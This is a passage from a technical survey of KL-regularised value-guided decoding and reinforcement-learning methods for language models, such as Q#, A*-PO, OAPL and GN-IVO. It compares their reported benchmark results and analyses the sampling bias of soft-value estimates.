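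The difference in KL divergence is much larger, with controlled decoding's divergence two to three times that of Q#. The earlier comparison of weights suggests that mean guidance shifts probabilities too far on easy problems, which may explain part of the gap. When Zhou and colleagues lowered $\beta$ on held-out GSM8K problems, controlled decoding's divergence rose steeply and its accuracy eventually fell below that of the unguided model. Q# was more stable and gave a better trade-off between accuracy and divergence.

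If the divergences are in nats per response, neither Q# nor controlled decoding comes close to the optimum of the penalised objective. On GSM8K with Llama 3 and $\beta = 0.1$, Q# has a reward of 0.784 and a penalty of 0.265, so its objective value is 0.52. The value for controlled decoding is 0.14. The unguided model has no penalty and scores 0.69, and an exactly optimal policy can't score lower than that. Q#'s gain of 9.3 points over the unguided model would offset a divergence of at most 0.93 nats, but its divergence was 2.65 nats.

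Prediction errors are a likely cause, since they shift the probabilities at every token whether or not the shift improves the answer. Part of the measured divergence might also come from the sampling settings, a temperature of 0.8 and a cut-off that discards the least likely tokens. These experiments are evidence that Q# approximates the optimal soft value better than mean guidance does, but they don't show that it attains that value.

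A small value network can guide a much larger model. With Llama 3.1 70B on MATH, a 1B network raised accuracy from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3B network raised it to 64.1%. With Llama 3 70B, the gains were about one point, and majority-vote accuracy over eight responses fell slightly. Zhou and colleagues give no controlled decoding results for the 70B models.

All these reference models date from 2024, and both benchmarks have since become easy for leading models. It is still unclear whether the accuracy margin would grow or vanish on harder problems. It might grow because mean guidance is weakest where success is rare, but 16 samples also give the network little to learn from on those problems.

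### Which parts of the method matter

Zhou and colleagues varied the design on problems held out from the training sets, and measured accuracy in per cent:

| Training prefixes | Network | Loss | Rounds | GSM8K, Llama 3 | MATH, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the switch | V-type | Cross-entropy | 1 | 80.5 | 64.5 |
| All after the switch | Q-type | Cross-entropy | 1 | 81.4 | 66.4 |
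| All after the switch | V-type | Squared error | 1 | 81.4 | 65.4 |
| All after the switch | V-type | Cross-entropy | 1 | 82.3 | 67.4 |
| All after the switch | V-type | Cross-entropy | 2 | 83.5 | 68.5 |

Training on every prefix after the switch gives the largest gain, 1.8 and 2.9 points. Many of these examples share a rollout, so they aren't independent, but there are far more of them. Cross-entropy adds 0.9 and 2.0 points over squared error, and the second round adds 1.2 and 1.1. A third round brought no major improvement.

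These gains are about as large as the accuracy margin over controlled decoding. If the baseline used squared error and a fixed dataset, as in the original controlled decoding work, then the loss and the extra data, rather than the soft value, could account for most of the margin. Computing both the exact weights and the mean-guidance weights from the same trained classifier's predictions would isolate the effect of the soft value.

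The network can also choose the best of several complete responses, guided or not, because it predicts whether each answer is correct. On GSM8K with Llama 3, choosing the best of eight responses gave an accuracy of 85.9% without guidance and 86.0% with it. On MATH with Llama 3.1, accuracy was 54.0% in both cases. Guiding each token therefore added almost nothing to choosing the best of eight, though it raised the accuracy of weighted voting slightly, by 0.7 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH.

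### Letting the guided policy finish the response

Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) object in *MAVIS* that Q# can learn about high rewards only if they appear in the reference model's rollouts, which may take enormous amounts of data when rewards are graded and have no fixed range. Guided prefixes can partly relieve this problem by starting the reference model's rollouts where high rewards are more common, but only after some high rewards have been found.

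*MAVIS* therefore generates the whole response with the guided policy. It branches each response at random points, labels each prefix with the average reward of its completions, trains a value network on these labels, and repeats with the new policy. If the labels include the full KL penalty and the values are exact, each round improves the policy. In the two-branch tree, for example, re-evaluating the mean-guided policy once raises the right branch's value from 0.05 to its exact soft value of 0.70.

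The drawback is that the training target changes with each new policy, which has different values and needs fresh rollouts. The practical version also makes the penalty optional and gives it its own weight. Without the penalty, the same re-evaluation would value the right branch at almost 1, because it would ignore how far the policy moves from the reference model to reach the reward.

Carleton and colleagues mainly aim to combine several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, with weights that the user chooses at decoding time. They train one value network per objective and add up the weighted predictions. This is exact for complete responses, because their rewards add, but the soft values of prefixes generally don't. Suppose half the completions of a prefix score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the other half the reverse. With equal weights, every completion has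 a combined reward of 0.5, so the true soft value is 0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, each separate soft value is 0.93, and so is their weighted average. The average is too high because it treats both objectives as achievable together, although no completion achieves both. Zhou and colleagues suggest interpolating classifiers for several objectives as a next step for Q#, and the interpolation would have to avoid the same error.

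Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, also retrain a value network on responses from the guided policy. They sample four responses per prompt, run two rounds, and use squared error on the final reward. GPT-4 preferred their method to the base model in 77.5% of comparisons on multi-turn dialogue. They define the optimal value as the expected reward under the optimal policy, without the KL penalty, so their network estimates a different quantity from the one Q# estimates. Their summarisation test doesn't include Q# as a baseline.

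### Preferences instead of rewards

*PITA* adapts the identity to data that record only which of two responses a judge prefers. At each prefix, it compares completions sampled from the reference model with that model's greedy completion, which always takes the most likely token. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of such choices, the reward of one response minus that of another is the log-odds that the judge prefers the first. If $P$ is the probability that the judge prefers a sampled completion to the greedy one, the exact weight for a token is proportional to the average of $(P/(1-P))^{1/\beta}$ over the reference model's completions.

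The practical algorithm in *PITA* departs from this formula by training a network to predict the average of $P$ and then converting that average into odds. Suppose that after one token, half the completions win with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, while after another token every completion wins with probability 0.5. At $\beta = 0.5$, the formula gives these tokens weights of about 40 and 1. *PITA* gives both a weight of 1, because both averages are 0.5. It averages before exponentiating, so it loses the spread of outcomes that Q# was designed to capture.

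On GSM8K with Llama 3 8B, Bobbili and colleagues report an accuracy of 77.1% for *PITA*, with a KL divergence of 6.15. They also trained a reward model on the preference data and ran Q# on its scores. That version reached 67.2%, below the unguided model's 69.1%, and they attribute the drop to unreliable reward estimates. Q# optimises whatever reward it receives, including any errors in it. The paper's accuracy, majority-vote and divergence figures for ordinary Q# are identical to the original ones, so they are probably copied and can't count as an independent test.

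### Blocks instead of tokens

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so guiding every token takes a lot of compute and lets errors build up. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), largely the same group that developed Q#, instead guide generation in blocks of 4,096 tokens. Responses stop at 16,384 tokens, so the value network intervenes at most four times.

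The training data resembles that of Q#. Four DeepSeek models of different sizes wrote partial solutions to about 45,000 maths problems, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, completed them from random points. A 1.5B network then learned from 2.5 million of these completions to predict whether a response would end up correct, incorrect or unfinished. Its value for a prefix is the predicted probability of a correct answer, which is the mean return. The search extends each partial solution with two candidate blocks and keeps the half of the candidates with the highest values. As with blockwise controlled decoding, only the ranking matters, so $\beta$ has no effect. The final answer is chosen by a vote among the finished responses, weighted by their predicted values.

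Wang and colleagues tested the method on 120 problems from four American maths competitions. With the 1.5B model and 256 responses per problem, plain majority voting solved 39.7%, voting weighted by the value network solved 43.2%, and the full search solved 45.7%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from scoring finished responses, and the rest came from guidance during generation. Choosing blocks at random gave worse results, so the guidance did have an effect. Some of the benefit may come from avoiding unfinished answers, since up to half of the unguided responses reached the length limit and the search produced shorter ones.

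In a test of block sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens on one of the competitions, smaller blocks gave worse results. This fits the authors' argument that an imperfect value network does more harm when the decoder uses it more often, although the decoder in this test selected blocks, whereas Q# reweights token probabilities.

Block-level search also takes more computation than it appears to. Wang and colleagues estimate that the value network adds 0.024% to the computation of a 1.5B generator, but they count only one token per block. The network has to read the whole block to judge it, so a 1.5B value network does about as much arithmetic as the 1.5B generator and roughly doubles the total. With a 14B generator, it adds about 11%. Reading a finished block is faster than writing one because the network can process its tokens in parallel, but a comparison at equal arithmetic would give the small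 model's majority vote about twice as many samples.

Larger generators gained unevenly from the same value network. The 7B model improved from 50.5% with majority voting to 56.4% with search. The 14B model improved only from 59.6% to 61.0%, and its accuracy on the 2025 AIME, one of the four competitions, fell from 67.0% to 59.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's reasoning differs too much from the training data. The labels are also a problem because they record how often the 1.5B model succeeds from a prefix. If a line of reasoning is too hard for that model to finish but easy for the 14B model, even a perfectly trained network will give it a low value.

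## Training a policy on values estimated from reference samples

Q# runs its value network for every token it generates. Training can instead build the same reweighting into the policy, after which generation takes no more compute than before. The identity gives each sampled response a numerical target for this training.

### The regression target

The proof of the identity already contains the equation that training needs. For a prompt $x$ and a complete response $y$,

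$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^{\star}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^{\star}(x).$$

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage, the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the optimal soft value of its prompt. A training method can fit this equation by least squares. It samples responses, inserts an estimate $\hat V^{\star}$, and adjusts the policy to reduce

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\bigg[\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y) - \hat V^{\star}(x)\big)\Big)^2\bigg].$$

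If $\hat V^{\star}$ is exact, the quantity being squared equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi^{\star})$, so the loss is zero only when the policy matches $\pi^{\star}$ on every response the sampling covers.

Some methods avoid $V^{\star}$ by comparing two responses to the same prompt. For example, REBEL fits the difference between their log-ratios to the difference between their rewards, which cancels $V^{\star}$. If $V^{\star}$ is known in advance, one response per update is enough, but the estimate has to come from other responses. Zhang (2026) points out in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that the exponentiated average of a single sample is that sample's reward, so its estimated advantage is zero whether it was right or wrong.

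The responses in the loss can come from any distribution that covers every possible response. A policy gradient method needs responses from the current policy, or has to weight each older response by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled. Over thousands of tokens, these ratios can become extreme. Zhang shows that, on samples from the reference policy, the gradient of the squared loss is the gradient of the KL-regularised objective with this ratio removed. The loss and the objective have the same optimum if the model can represent $\pi^{\star}$. If it can't, their optima may be different policies.

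When the responses come from the current policy, an error in $\hat V^{\star}$ adds noise but leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the error multiplies the average gradient of the policy's log-probabilities, which is zero. On older responses that average is generally not zero, so the error biases the update.

### A*-PO

Brantley and colleagues build a two-stage method on this loss. First, they sample $N$ responses to every training prompt from the reference model and compute

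$$\hat V^{\star}(x) = \beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}\Big).$$

The first stage, estimating values from the reference policy's samples, happens once and needs no gradients, so fast inference software can generate the samples in parallel. In the second stage, each update samples one response per prompt from the current policy and takes a gradient step on the squared loss. PPO needs a value network here. GRPO, the method behind many reasoning models, needs a group of responses to each prompt because it compares each response's reward with the group's average.

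The main experiments trained three Qwen2.5 base models on 7,500 competition problems from MATH, with $N = 8$. The table gives training time on four H100 GPUs (including the first stage), the KL divergence from the base model, and the percentage accuracy on the 500 test problems of MATH500.

| Model (accuracy before training) | Method | Hours | KL | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (45.8) | PPO | 10.8 | 0.151 | 57.0 |
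| | GRPO | 15.0 | 0.091 | 58.0 |
| | REBEL | 10.3 | 0.098 | 57.8 |
| | A*-PO | 6.9 | 0.069 | 57.8 |
| 3B (50.8) | PPO | 13.6 | 0.111 | 65.8 |
| | GRPO | 18.3 | 0.102 | 66.0 |
| | REBEL | 12.9 | 0.099 | 67.0 |
| | A*-PO | 8.8 | 0.082 | 66.2 |
| 7B (62.8) | PPO | 20.5 | 0.133 | 74.4 |
| | GRPO | 20.2 | 0.172 | 73.2 |
| | REBEL | 14.7 | 0.124 | 74.6 |
| | A*-PO | 11.0 | 0.078 | 76.2 |

Accuracy is about equal at the two smaller sizes. At 7B, A*-PO leads REBEL by 1.6 points, or eight problems. A*-PO came first or second in 11 of 12 comparisons across MATH500 and three other benchmarks. It has a clearer advantage in speed, taking roughly half as long as GRPO at every size.

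Part of that advantage comes from A*-PO generating fewer responses. Over 25 passes through the data, it generates 33 per prompt, eight before training and 25 during it, while GRPO with groups of two generates 50. Groups of two are also a weak setting for GRPO, which learns nothing from a prompt when both responses get the same reward.

A*-PO stayed closer in KL to the base model than PPO and GRPO did, but any of three differences in training could explain this. PPO and GRPO used a KL weight of 0.0001, a tenth of the weight in A*-PO's regression. They also used a bonus for randomness, which A*-PO doesn't have. GRPO also made twice as many updates.

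Brantley and colleagues also trained a 1.5B reasoning model on responses of up to 16,384 tokens. Training took 49 hours with A*-PO, 88 with PPO and 90 with GRPO. Average accuracy on four recent competitions rose from 15.2% before training to 21.6% with A*-PO, 21.5% with PPO and 21.0% with GRPO. However, the PPO-trained model solved 55% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 51% for the A*-PO-trained model.

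### Two values of β

The derivation has a single $\beta$, but the experiments use $\beta_1 = 1/2$ to estimate $V^{\star}$ and $\beta_2 = 0.001$ in the regression. Brantley and colleagues explain that a large $\beta_1$ gives a smoother estimate, while a small $\beta_2$ lets the policy maximise the reward more freely. Their convergence theorem assumes $\beta_1 = \beta_2$.

The mismatch between $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ makes the regression impossible to fit. If the reference model solved a prompt once in eight attempts, the prompt's estimated value at $\beta_1 = 1/2$ is 0.294, so a correct response has an advantage of 0.706. Dividing by $\beta_2 = 0.001$ gives a target log-ratio of about 706 nats. If both parameters were 0.001, the estimated value would be 0.998 and the target log-ratio 2.1 nats, which would make correct responses eight times as likely.

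What remains is close to an ordinary policy gradient. If the policy has moved 40 nats from the reference model on some response, the log-ratio term contributes only 0.04 to the residual. The update for a fresh response is then roughly proportional to

$$\big(r(x,y) - \hat V^{\star}(x)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $\hat V^{\star}$ acts as a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward to reduce noise. The experiments therefore show that a baseline computed in advance from reference samples works well. They don't show that the trained policy approaches the optimum of the penalised objective at either value of $\beta$.

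An ablation on $\beta_1$ compares the soft value with the plain mean, which is the limit of infinite $\beta_1$. Training reward and MATH500 accuracy improved as $\beta_1$ fell from infinity to about 1/8. The soft value may do better only because it is higher than the mean. The policy improves during training while $\hat V^{\star}$ stays fixed, so a baseline somewhat above the reference model's success rate is closer to the policy's later performance. For a prompt that the reference model solves half the time, $\hat V^{\star}$ at $\beta_1 = 1/2$ is 0.72.

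Brantley and colleagues also varied $N$ from 1 to 32 with the 3B model. As $N$ grew, the regression loss fell steadily and training reward rose almost steadily, but MATH500 accuracy levelled off at about $N = 8$. They tentatively suggest that eight samples describe the relevant range well enough because the trained model's accuracy lies between the reference model's chance of solving a problem at least once in four attempts and its chance in eight. A simpler possibility is that, beyond eight samples, the noise in the single training response outweighs the remaining noise in the baseline.

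The first-stage samples can also be used to filter out prompts. If all $N$ responses to a prompt fail, $\hat V^{\star}$ is 0, so any further failure has an advantage of 0 and teaches the policy almost nothing. With $N = 8$, dropping these prompts cut training time by 28% and gave the highest accuracy in the comparison. Filtering also discards some solvable problems, since a prompt with a 10% success rate has a 43% chance of eight failures. The main results above use no filtering.

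### OAPL: the lagging model as the reference

A*-PO trains on responses sampled from the current model, which large training systems often don't have. In these systems, a trainer updates the model while a separate inference engine generates text with an older copy. Even with identical weights, the two can assign different probabilities to the same text because their arithmetic differs. GRPO implementations usually correct for this with probability ratios, clipping extreme values.

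The method in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, called OAPL, makes the inference engine's policy the reference policy. The same loss then applies to the responses already available:

1. Copy the trainer's weights to the inference engine.
2. Sample a group of eight responses per prompt and estimate $\hat V^{\star}$ from their rewards.
3. Train on the squared loss for $L$ gradient steps, using the engine's own recorded probabilities in the log-ratio.
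4. Discard the old responses and start again.

Discarding the data ensures that each $\hat V^{\star}$ and each log-ratio refer to the same reference policy, and requires re-estimating the soft value for each new reference. The penalty applies only to departures from the latest copy, so nothing keeps the policy close to the original model. If every round reached its optimum, $T$ rounds at $\beta$ would multiply the original model's probabilities by $\exp(Tr/\beta)$, up to normalisation, as would a single round at $\beta/T$.

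OAPL also uses two temperatures, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0.001$. With 0/1 rewards and $\beta_1 = 1$, $\hat V^{\star}$ is at most 0.12 above the group's average reward. The small $\beta_2$ may restrain the policy more than it does in A*-PO, because OAPL's responses are much longer. If each of 10,000 tokens becomes less likely by 0.05 nats, the log-ratio is −500 nats and contributes −0.5 to the residual. The guarantee that old responses lead to the right optimum requires equal temperatures, so the evidence that OAPL tolerates long lags is experimental.

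In the maths experiments, OAPL trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with a new copy every 50 steps, while GRPO's data could be at most one step old. Averaged over three runs, OAPL scored higher on all three sets of 2025 competition problems with one, five or ten attempts per problem. These scores use each run's best accuracy during training, which inflates the results for both methods. GRPO's responses became much less varied during training, while OAPL's did not. OAPL also remained stable when the copy was replaced only every 100 steps.

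The longest lag occurred in a coding experiment that aimed to match DeepCoder, a 14B model trained with a modified GRPO. The base model wrote eight responses to each of DeepCoder's training prompts, and the trainer took 418 gradient steps on them before the model generating responses was updated. The resulting model then answered 4,000 of the prompts, and training ended after four passes over those answers. On 279 LiveCodeBench problems, OAPL matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder with about 200,000 training responses instead of 650,000.

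Two details weaken the comparison of accuracies. DeepCoder's developers reported 60.6% on this benchmark, but *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* reports a lower score, which its authors could not reconcile with that figure. The paper also reports OAPL's score from whichever of four checkpoints did best on the test problems.

### A target for every token

The losses so far give one residual to a whole response, which raises or lowers the probability of all its tokens together. The soft values of prefixes allow a finer division. If appending token $a$ to prefix $s$ gives $s'$, and the reward comes only at the end, then

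$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^{\star}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = V^{\star}(s') - V^{\star}(s),$$

where $V^{\star}$ of a finished response means its reward. Added up over a response, these equations give the earlier one.

In the three-response example, the middle response starts with B and then earns 0.5. Its overall target is a log-ratio of +0.23 nats, so the response-level loss initially raises the probability of both steps. The token-level targets are +0.59 nats for B, because it made the top reward possible, and −0.36 nats for the next step, because it missed that reward.

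Zhang proves that fitting the token-level equations by least squares has the same unique optimum as the response-level regression, provided that transitions are deterministic and the soft value of every prefix is exact. The token-level loss sums the squares of the token residuals, while the response-level loss squares their sum. The paper contains no experiments. A network trained as in Q# could supply the prefix values.

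The main algorithm in Zhang replaces soft values with the sampling policy's ordinary advantages. It can estimate their effect on the gradient from one response per prompt, even if tool outputs are random. But it trains towards the same policy that controlled decoding uses, with the sampling policy as the reference. In the two-branch tree at $\beta = 0.1$, an exact first round of training would therefore still favour the wrong branch. Later rounds would start from the improved policy and could correct this.

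### Labels for reasoning steps

Prefix values can also come directly from sampling. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and a common way to label its training data is to sample completions from each step and record how many are correct. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, instead label a step with

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\eta r}\big].$$

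This is the optimal soft value with $\eta = 1/\beta$. A large $\eta$ therefore means a weak penalty, the reverse of the convention in the Q# paper.

Two existing labelling schemes are limiting cases. As $\eta$ approaches zero, the label approaches the fraction of correct completions, known as a soft label. As $\eta$ goes to infinity, the label approaches 1 if any completion is correct and 0 otherwise, known as a hard label. If four of 16 completions are correct, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. Zhang and colleagues used $\eta = 2$ and $\eta = 10$ for data from two different models, which would give labels of 0.48 and 0.86 in this example.

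They also give an equivalent formula for completions sampled from the optimal policy, with both signs reversed:

$$-\frac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\star}}\big[e^{-\eta r}\big].$$

The reversal matters if the completions come from a model that training has already improved. In the three-response example, this formula gives the correct 0.384, while the original formula applied to the optimal policy's samples would give 0.67. During training, the policy is between the reference and the optimum, so neither formula is exact.

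To test the labels, Zhang and colleagues trained one process reward model on each kind of label. They then generated 16 solutions per question with a 7B language model, used the reward model to select the best one, and trained the language model on the selected solutions. The table gives the resulting percentage accuracies for two language models.

| Step labels | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
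|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9 | 28.6 | 82.0 | 42.8 |
| Soft labels | 78.5 | 30.4 | 82.9 | 42.8 |
| Hard labels | 79.0 | 31.5 | 82.4 | 43.8 |
| Soft value | 79.7 | 32.5 | 83.4 | 44.7 |

The soft value beats the next best label by 0.5 to 1.0 points in every column, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points. The theory doesn't predict this gain. Each solution is scored by its worst step, and with 0/1 rewards, exact soft values rank steps in the same order as exact success rates, so selecting by either would always give the same solution.

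The improvement has to come from how well a network learns each kind of label from 16 noisy samples. Soft values spread out the low success rates, which may make promising steps on hard problems easier to recognise. Tuning could also contribute, since the best $\eta$ (1 or 2 on MATH and 15 on GSM8K) was found on the test problems.

### Normalising within a group

The soft value of the prompt is the same for all responses to it, so a method that only compares responses never has to estimate it. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, use this for prefixes as well as complete responses. Their method, GN-IVO, samples $K$ responses and cuts them all at the same random position, which gives prefixes $s_1, \dots, s_K$. It then minimises

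$$-\sum_{i} w_i \log\frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j}, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi(s_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x)},$$

where the weight $w_i$ is $\exp(r_i/\beta)$ for the finished response. At the optimum, $\rho_i$ is proportional to $\exp(V^{\star}(s_i)/\beta)$, so the policy learns the relative soft values of prefixes without a value network. The reference policy is a copy of the current policy, renewed at each iteration as in OAPL.

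For stability, the implementation divides the weights by their sum within the group. The proof that the method recovers the soft values doesn't cover this change, which matters most in small groups. In the two-branch tree at $\beta = 0.1$, the exact soft values give the right branch 99.8% of the weight. If a group has one response from each branch, normalisation gives the right branch nearly all the weight when its response earns the reward of 1, which happens 5% of the time, and 27% otherwise. Its average weight is therefore 31%, so the training signal at the first token favours the left branch. In a larger group the sum of the weights varies less, which reduces the error.

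Choi and colleagues report that GN-IVO beats GRPO on most maths benchmarks, but some of the gains are tiny. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GN-IVO solved 62.5% of the AMC 2023 problems and GRPO solved 60.0%, a difference of one problem out of 40. The evidence from dialogue is stronger. With Llama 3.2 3B, GN-IVO's average score from the reward models was 3.37, compared with 2.01 for GRPO. A version of GN-IVO that compares only complete responses scored 2.56, so prefix comparisons seem to account for much of the gain. On summaries, which are short, prefix comparisons made almost no difference.

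### Learning soft values without reference rollouts

Soft values can also come from the policy's own experience. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* adds a value output $V$ to the language model and defines

$$Q(s,a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V(s).$$

With this parameterisation, training $Q$ also trains the policy. The bootstrapped targets combine the rewards of the current policy's responses with the model's own later predictions, so they shift as the policy changes. They estimate the current policy's value, so the method approaches $Q^{\star}$ only by repeatedly improving the policy. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* shows that the method's updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO. On summarisation and dialogue, the method optimised the penalised objective about as well as PPO, and a language-model judge preferred its responses.

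Cohen and colleagues' Soft Policy Optimization likewise expresses soft values through the policy's log-ratios, without a separate value network, and can also learn from other policies' responses. Neither method needs a set of reference rollouts for each prompt, but both have to learn the value that A*-PO computes directly from eight samples.

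## Bias and variance when the average is estimated from samples

The identity averages over every response the reference policy could write, but a training run may have only eight rollouts per prompt. If the reference policy rarely solves the prompt, usually all eight fail, and the estimated soft value is then zero however high the true value is.

The estimate is the one A*-PO uses, $\hat V^{\star} = \beta \log\big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{r_i/\beta}\big)$ for $N$ rollouts with returns $r_i$. The average inside the logarithm is unbiased, but its logarithm is not. Because the logarithm is concave, an average that comes out too low pulls it down by more than an equally large error upwards pushes it up. The estimate is therefore too low on average. Expanding the logarithm around the true average gives the approximate size of the errors when $N$ is large:

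$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{\beta\,\mathrm{CV}^2}{2N}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} \approx \frac{\beta\,\mathrm{CV}}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here CV is the coefficient of variation of $\exp(\text{return}/\beta)$, its standard deviation divided by its mean. Dividing $\exp(\text{return}/\beta)$ by its mean gives the ratio of a response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference policy. The variance of this ratio is $\mathrm{CV}^2$, which is also the χ²-divergence of the optimal policy from the reference policy. The estimate is therefore least reliable where the optimal policy differs most from the reference.

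### Eight rollouts of a hard prompt

Suppose the reference policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, a correct answer earns 1, and $N = 8$. The table gives the exact distribution of the estimate at two values of $\beta$.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| True soft value | 0.70 | 0.139 |
| Estimate with no success (66% of draws) | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate with one success (28%) | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Estimate with two or more successes (6%) | at least 0.86 | at least 0.48 |
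| Average estimate | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Standard deviation | 0.38 | 0.16 |

At $\beta = 0.1$ the estimate is either 0 or at least 0.79, so it is never close to the true value of 0.70. Raising $\beta$ to 1/2 cuts the bias from 0.43 to 0.03 and more than halves the standard deviation, but it does so by changing the quantity being estimated, which falls to a fifth of its former size. The standard deviation therefore grows relative to the true value, from about half the true value to slightly more than the true value itself. A larger $\beta$ helps if the error matters on the scale of the reward, as it does for a baseline in training.

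The approximate bias formula fails here because the expansion requires $N$ to be much larger than $\mathrm{CV}^2$, which is about 19 at $\beta = 0.1$.

| N (at β = 0.1) | Chance of no success | Average estimate | Exact bias | Bias from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.05 | −0.65 | −0.95 |
| 8 | 66% | 0.27 | −0.43 | −0.12 |
| 32 | 19% | 0.57 | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.69 | −0.014 | −0.009 |

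With one rollout, the estimate is that rollout's return, so its average is the reference mean value. As $N$ grows, the average estimate rises from this mean to the optimal soft value. On average, the effect of a small sample is therefore similar to that of a large $\beta$, because the estimate leaves out most of what a policy could gain by favouring rare successes.

These errors greatly affect a regression that uses the same $\beta$ throughout. The correct target for a successful response is a log-ratio of $(1 - 0.70)/0.1 = 3.0$ nats, which makes the response about 20 times as likely as under the reference policy. If all eight reference rollouts failed, the target becomes 10 nats, or a factor of 22,000. No policy can reach this target for all successful responses, because their total probability under the reference policy is 5% and cannot rise above 1.

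Eight failures have identical returns, so an error bar computed from them has width zero and doesn't show that the estimate could be wrong. Chatterjee and Diaconis discuss this problem in general in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) and call the variance computed from the sample an inherently unreliable test of convergence.

### How many samples are enough

Estimating $Z$ from the reference policy's rollouts is a case of importance sampling, which uses samples from one distribution to compute averages under another. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the required number of samples is roughly

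$$N \approx \exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\star}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

The estimate is accurate with high probability when the sample size is well above this number, but when it is well below, even the estimated average of the constant function 1 is wrong. The constant function is the worst case in the proof, and it is the case that matters here because the importance-sampling estimate of its average is the estimated $Z$ divided by the true $Z$.

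The threshold is sharp only on a logarithmic scale. If $\log(\pi^{\star}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ typically varies by $s$ nats between responses drawn from the optimal policy, the threshold is determined only to within a factor of about $e^{s}$ in either direction.

For the hard prompt at $\beta = 0.1$, the divergence is 2.99 nats, which gives 20 samples, or $1/p$, where $p$ is the reference policy's success probability. Lowering $\beta$ further barely changes this, because the optimal policy already succeeds 99.9% of the time.

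Graded rewards can be much worse. For Gaussian returns with standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\mathrm{CV}^2 = e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2} - 1, \qquad e^{\mathrm{KL}} = e^{\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these are 54 and 7. Halving $\beta$ raises them to 8.9 million and about 3,000. The variance can therefore greatly overstate the number of samples needed, as Chatterjee and Diaconis stress. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) nevertheless finds that the χ²-divergence governs both sufficient and necessary sample sizes for averages of bounded functions. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives a minimum sample size from either divergence, depending on the class of functions that must be averaged accurately. For the soft value, the function is fixed, so the KL figure is the more useful guide.

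### The guarantee for Q#

Q# fits a network to returns from many prefixes, so its errors depend on the whole training process. Zhou and colleagues bound the total shortfall of the policies from $K$ rounds of training:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{\star} - V^{\pi_k}\big) \lesssim A\,V^{\max}\Big(\sqrt{C\textstyle\sum_{h,k}\mathrm{CV}_{h,k}^2} + C \max_h E_h\Big).$$

$V^{\pi_k}$ is the penalised value of the policy in round $k$, $A$ is the number of possible next tokens, and $V^{\max}$ is the highest possible return. $C$ combines the allowed failure probability with the cumulative error of the learning algorithm, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor.

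$\mathrm{CV}_{h,k}$ is the coefficient of variation defined above, averaged over the prefixes of length $h$ that the guided policy reaches, each followed by a random token. If it stays constant, the average shortfall per round falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$. If the reference policy's return from each prefix is deterministic, the $\mathrm{CV}_{h,k}$ term vanishes and the average shortfall falls almost as fast as $1/K$.

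The envelope $E_h$ is the largest value of $\exp((V^{\max} - Q^{\star})/\beta)$ over the prefixes and tokens that the reference policy can produce. It is large when some reachable prefix has a soft value far below the best possible return. In the two-branch tree, the left branch always gives 0.1, so its CV is zero, but at $\beta = 0.1$ this branch still makes the envelope at least $e^9$, or about 8,100.

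The theorem assumes deterministic transitions and realizability, meaning the class of functions the network can represent includes the reference policy's true return distribution. It also assumes a learning algorithm whose cumulative error stays small as data arrive. It doesn't need the stronger condition, common in reinforcement learning theory, that the class also includes the result of applying a Bellman update to any of its members.

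For 0/1 rewards, a corollary replaces the exponential bounds with bounds that depend only on $p$, the chance of success after a given prefix and token. $\mathrm{CV}^2$ is at most $(1-p)/p$ and the envelope is at most $1/p$. At $p = 0.05$ these bounds are 19 and 20 for every $\beta$, whereas $e^{1/\beta}$ is 22,026 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 485 million at $\beta = 0.05$. The network also needs only to represent the success probability.

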